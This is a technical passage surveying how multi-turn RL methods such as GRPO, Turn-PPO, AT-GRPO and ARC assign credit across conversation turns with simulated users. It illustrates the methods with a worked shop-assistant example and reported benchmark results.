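Simulating the user allows the group comparison that a live conversation rules out. The simulated user is usually another language model, instructed to play a person with a certain goal. The trainer can start the same conversation several times, let the policy and the simulated user finish each one, and score each conversation as a whole. GRPO's formula then works as before, with whole conversations in place of single answers. For example, *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) samples 32 conversations of up to seven exchanges for each prompt and rewards only the final result.

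The text of a conversation includes the user's messages, which the policy did not write. If the loss included them, a successful conversation would also train the policy to write the user's messages. Zeng, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Theory of Mind*, therefore multiply each token's term by a mask, 1 for tokens the policy sampled and 0 for the user's, and average over the policy's tokens only. The policy still receives the user's messages as context. The policy gradient has no terms for the user's replies, so masking them loses nothing.

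However, the policy influences which replies it gets. A clarifying question takes the user some effort to answer and helps only if a later answer improves, while a wrong assumption in the first turn can spoil every later turn. The trainer has to divide one final score among turns that contributed very differently to it.

### Dividing one score among three turns

Khebour and Krishnaswamy (2026), in *When to Ask, When to Answer*, study a task where this division is easy to follow. A customer mentions an item in a shop, and the assistant must work out which one. The reward is 1 for naming the right item, −1 for naming a wrong one, and −0.1 for each question. A scripted user answers every question truthfully.

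Suppose two jackets fit the customer's description and differ only in brand. The trainer samples four conversations from this start, the group size in the experiments:

| Conversation | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Asks the brand | Asks the price | Right answer | 0.8 |
| B | Asks the brand | Right answer | | 0.9 |
| C | Asks the price | Asks the brand | Right answer | 0.8 |
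| D | Asks the price | Asks the size | Wrong answer | −1.2 |

In conversation A, the first question is useful and the second is redundant. The next table shows the credit each turn receives under three methods, without GRPO's division by the standard deviation.

| Turn of conversation A | Trajectory-level GRPO | Grouping by turn number | Value model per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful question | +0.475 | +0.475 | +0.525 |
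| Redundant question | +0.475 | +0.475 | −0.05 |
| Right answer | +0.475 | +0.667 | 0 |

Trajectory-level GRPO subtracts the mean total, 0.325, from A's 0.8 and gives the result to every token the policy wrote.

Grouping by turn number compares conversations by the reward still to come at each turn. At turn 2 these rewards are 0.9, 1, 0.9 and −1.1, with a mean of 0.425, so the redundant question still gets an advantage of +0.475. At turn 3 only A, C and D remain, and A's answer looks good because D's wrong guess lowers the mean.

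For the last column, suppose the value model predicts a remaining reward of 0.325 at the start, 0.95 once the brand is known, and 1 just before the final answer. The prediction of 0.95 is right if the policy, knowing the brand, answers at once half the time and asks a redundant question first the other half. The useful question then gets a credit of −0.1 + 0.95 − 0.325 = 0.525, the redundant one gets −0.1 + 1 − 0.95 = −0.05, and the final answer gets 0. These credits add up to 0.475, the same figure that GRPO gave to each turn.

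*On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) describes GRPO's error as a bias that grows with each turn, because the group mean estimates only the value of the starting point. This is true of a single turn's advantage, but the mean is still a valid baseline, so without the division by the standard deviation the expected gradient keeps the right direction. The gradient estimate does become noisier. For example, A's redundant question would have received −0.025 instead of +0.475 if D had guessed right, although D's luck has nothing to do with A's question.

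Grouping by turn number is also sound on average if each turn is scored on all the reward still to come, but not if it is scored only on its immediate reward. *Back to the Definition* (2026) criticises the version of GRPO with process supervision that uses only the immediate reward. All four conversations open with a question that carries a penalty of 0.1, so under that version the first turn would get no credit in any of them, whether or not the question was useful.

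Khebour and Krishnaswamy first taught Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to imitate an ideal questioner and then trained it with trajectory-level GRPO. The GRPO training made it worse on the harder cases. Where two questions were needed, the model asked exactly two and answered correctly 85.9% of the time before GRPO, compared with 66.0% afterward. One of the five GRPO runs largely stopped asking second questions.

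Assigning credit to individual turns did not solve the problem by itself, though. ArCHer, an earlier method with a turn-level value model, reached 62.3%, while the paper's own method reached 85.3%. The paper's method freezes the model that writes the text and trains only a small component that chooses between asking and answering. It also tracks which items are still possible, so the gain has more than one possible source.

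Comparing conversations also can't teach a behaviour that none of them contains. Zeng and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO to write documents for a Qwen3-32B simulated user, whose opening request left out most of the requirements. The reward was the overlap with a reference document, minus a small penalty for the user's effort. Both before and after training, the model always submitted its first draft without using any feedback. When new instructions offered asking and drafting as separate actions, conversations lasted almost six turns, but with the task reward alone the score barely changed (18.1, compared with 17.9 for plain GRPO). It reached 19.1 when the model also learned to predict the user's replies. The user's words are the targets for that prediction, although the mask keeps them out of the policy gradient.

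### One action per turn

*Turn-PPO* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) treats a whole turn as a single action. The state is the conversation up to and including the latest incoming message, and the value model predicts the state's value at the last token of that message. Every token in the policy's reply then shares one advantage, as in the example above. PPO's clip also applies to the reply as a whole.

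The argument for this is that ordinary PPO mixes two different kinds of step. Within a reply, the next state is the current one plus a single token. At the end of a reply, the next state also includes a whole message that the policy could not control, which makes the value model's task harder.

Treating each turn as one step also makes it practical to set GAE's $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ below 1. Li and colleagues found that token-level PPO needed both at 1, but that $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\lambda = 0.9$ worked well at the turn level. With those values, the final reward has a direct weight of 35% in the advantage estimate for the first of ten turns. Over 1,000 single-token steps, that weight would be close to zero.

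The tests used WebShop, a simulated online shop, and Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. Rewards in both are computed automatically. GRPO sampled 16 attempts per task. The table gives average rewards.

| Task | Model | GRPO | Token-level PPO | Turn-PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | Qwen2.5-3B | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| WebShop | Qwen3-1.7B, no reasoning | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| WebShop | Qwen3-1.7B, reasoning | Crashed | 0.54 | 0.55 |
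| Sokoban | Qwen2.5-3B | Crashed | 1.93 | 2.29 |
| Sokoban | Qwen2.5-7B | Crashed | 2.90 | 3.74 |

On WebShop with reasoning, neither dropping the division by the standard deviation nor removing the KL penalty prevented GRPO's crash, and sampling more varied tasks only delayed it. Token-level PPO, like Turn-PPO, didn't crash, so the value model accounts for most of the improvement in stability. Turn-PPO's gain over token-level PPO is small on WebShop and larger on Sokoban, but it could come from clipping whole turns as much as from the advantages. Neither task involves a conversation with a real or simulated user, and a user's mood is probably harder to predict than the state of a puzzle.

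A trainer with a separate reward for each turn can also keep the token-level value model. *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents via Fine-Grained Reward Structure* (2025) adds each turn's reward at the turn's last token, and GAE propagates the credit back to earlier tokens.

### Comparing turns that share a history

The redundant question in conversation A got too much credit because the comparison included D, where the brand was still unknown at turn 2. Only B contained the same information as A at that point. Comparing A with B alone gives a mean of 0.95 and an advantage of −0.05 for the redundant question, the same advantage as the value model gives.

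Rewarding improvement instead of the absolute state doesn't fully remove the problem. In *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?*, Song, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen3.5-9B model to care for a simulated dementia patient. Fixed rules convert the simulator's notes on the patient's behaviour into distress and resistance levels from 0 to 3, and a turn's reward is the drop in each level. The trainer ranks these rewards across conversations at the same turn number, on a scale from −1 to 1, and adds ranks for the whole conversation.

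Using the change in distress means that a caregiver is not penalized for a patient who was upset from the start. But suppose one caregiver calms the patient completely in turn 1, and another lowers distress from 3 to 2 only in turn 3. The first caregiver ranks below the second at turn 3 because there is no distress left to reduce, even though the first patient is calm and the second is still upset. The ranks for the whole conversation only partly offset this.

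*Profile-Driven User Simulation via Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchical Rewards for Task-Oriented Dialogues* (2026) keeps a separate reward for each turn and normalises it with the mean and standard deviation of the conversations' average rewards. This avoids comparing rewards by turn number, and the advantages within a conversation average to its ordinary GRPO advantage. The baseline still doesn't depend on the earlier turns of the conversation.

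Another option is to compare turns that happen to have the same context. In *Progress- and Reliability-Oriented Group Policy Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a turn whose context is unique in the batch gets no signal from this comparison. *Hierarchy-of-Groups Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) found few steps with the same full history even in agent tasks, where a web page or a game board can recur exactly. Free conversation should have even fewer turns with the same history.

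A simulated user lets the trainer create the matches on purpose, by returning to a point in the conversation and sampling several replies there. This is the approach of AT-GRPO, which Peng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogue Model Optimization via Agent Game and Adaptive Tree-based GRPO*, developed for open-ended chat with characters in an online game. At each turn it works as follows:

1. The policy writes eight candidate replies to the same history.
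2. The simulated user responds to each one and estimates the probability $p$ of ending the conversation. The immediate reward is $1-p$.
3. The trainer continues each candidate for several exchanges, branching in two each time. It looks five exchanges ahead at the first of ten turns and fewer later on.
4. A candidate's final reward is 30% its immediate reward and 70% the average reward at the ends of its branches.
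5. The trainer compares the eight rewards as GRPO would, picks one candidate at random to continue the conversation, and repeats the process.

Looking ahead to later turns allows training to reward a question that annoys the user slightly but leads to a better conversation. It also requires generating many more exchanges. AT-GRPO generates about 946 per starting point, compared with 80 for GRPO, although a training step takes only 1.6 times as long. Branching eight ways at every turn would produce 4,096 branches after four exchanges.

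The simulated user was a Qwen3-32B model fine-tuned on real players' conversations. With a Qwen2.5-14B policy, conversations lasted 3.91 exchanges on average before reinforcement learning, 4.11 after GRPO and 5.23 after AT-GRPO. Because GRPO in this comparison also sampled all eight replies from the same history, the longer conversations after AT-GRPO are evidence for looking ahead, not for branching from a shared history.

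The gain was smaller with people. Five experts, who didn't know which model they were using, held 20 conversations with each. Conversations averaged 4.95 exchanges with AT-GRPO and 4.60 with GRPO. On a four-point scale, the experts rated AT-GRPO 2.77 for engagingness, GRPO 2.72 and the model before reinforcement learning 2.79, so the longer conversations were no more engaging. The reward encourages the model to keep the user talking, which may suit a game character but is a poor goal for an assistant whose user wants to finish a task.

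### When asking competes with answering

Even replies to the same history may not be comparable. Tong, Tan and colleagues (2026) argue in *ARC* that answering, asking for details and confirming a plan can all be reasonable at the same point, and that a reward model may be biased toward one of these styles. Suppose it scores two direct answers at 3.2 and 2.8 and two clarifying questions at 2.2 and 1.8. The group mean is 2.5, so both answers get positive advantages and both questions get negative ones. If the one-point gap between the styles' average scores reflects only this bias, training will gradually stop the policy from asking clarifying questions.

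Tong and colleagues split the variance of the advantages into a part between strategies and a part within them:

$$\text{Var}(A) = \big(\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}\big)\Big(1-\frac{1}{N}\Big)$$

for a group of $N$. In the example the two parts are 0.25 and 0.04, so style accounts for 86% of the variance. ARC removes the first part by adding an instruction to each training prompt, such as to clarify first or to answer directly. All the responses in a group follow the same instruction, and the better question now gets +0.2, as does the better answer. The trained model works without these instructions.

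This remedy can discard useful information, because the difference in reward between strategies can reflect a real difference in quality. In the jacket example, asking for the brand before answering is better than guessing, and the reward measures how much better. The policy can't learn that choice from groups that contain only questions or only answers. Under ARC, it has to learn it from the instructions in the training data, which two language models assigned, with people settling the unclear cases. ARC therefore makes most sense when the reward model's scores for style are less reliable than those assigned instructions.

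Tong and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on tool-use tasks with a hybrid reward and tested it on simulated customer service in τ-bench and τ²-bench. Averaged over the five test sets, the results were:

| Training method | Without ARC | With ARC |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 33.4% | 41.7% |
| PPO | 33.6% | 38.4% |
| DAPO | 34.1% | 34.2% |

The pattern only partly fits the explanation. DAPO compares responses within groups, like GRPO, but gained almost nothing, while PPO doesn't need groups and gained almost five points. PPO's value model receives the instruction and can adjust its predictions to the strategy, which would be consistent with the argument. But the instructions may also have helped by training the policy on a wider range of behaviour. ARC's objective also includes an entropy bonus, which directly encourages variety.

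### What a policy learns from an unrealistic user

All these groups depend on a simulated user, and language models playing that part are easier to deal with than real people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared GPT-4o as a simulated customer with real customers. Only 1% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29% of the customers', and 49% were polite, compared with 15%. Simulators also tend to include names, email addresses and order numbers that a customer would leave out. A policy trained with such a user gets little training in asking for missing details or dealing with irritation.

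Simulating the user has a large effect on measured performance. In *MIMESIS*, Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) found that a fixed GPT-5.5 agent succeeded in 63.6% of τ-bench conversations with real users, but in 82% to 84% when leading commercial models played the user.

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, tested how the choice of simulated user affects training. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with GRPO on conversations of up to five exchanges, using the average score from two judge models as the reward. They varied only the simulated user, which was either a model instructed to play a person or the same model fine-tuned on messages that real people had sent to chatbots. In a study with 283 participants, the assistant trained with the role-playing model won 50.6% of comparisons against the untrained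 assistant, no better than chance, although its reward had risen in training. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator won 58.1%. A larger fine-tuned simulator improved the assistant, but a larger role-playing model didn't.

Another approach is to make the simulated user more difficult. In *Stop Training Against Soft Users* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the user is a second policy that trains in alternation with the assistant. It earns reward for resisting the assistant's goal, but only if a judge finds its resistance rational. On a task of persuading people to donate to charity, a Qwen3-4B assistant trained this way succeeded with 78.8% of difficult simulated users, compared with 57.6% after imitation training alone. But a more difficult user is not necessarily more realistic. In emotional support, the same assistant succeeded with 99% of the easy users and 100% of the supposedly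 difficult ones.

Testing the assistant on simulators that were not used in its training is cheaper than running a study with people. In the experiments by Suh and colleagues, assistants trained with role-playing models did much worse with the fine-tuned simulator, while the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator also did well with the role-playing models. Phan and colleagues found a similar advantage for a simulator trained on human conversations and on 13 awkward habits of real users, such as changing the requirements halfway through. Agents trained with this simulator outperformed agents trained with GPT-5.5 as the user on all nine simulators that were not used to train either group.
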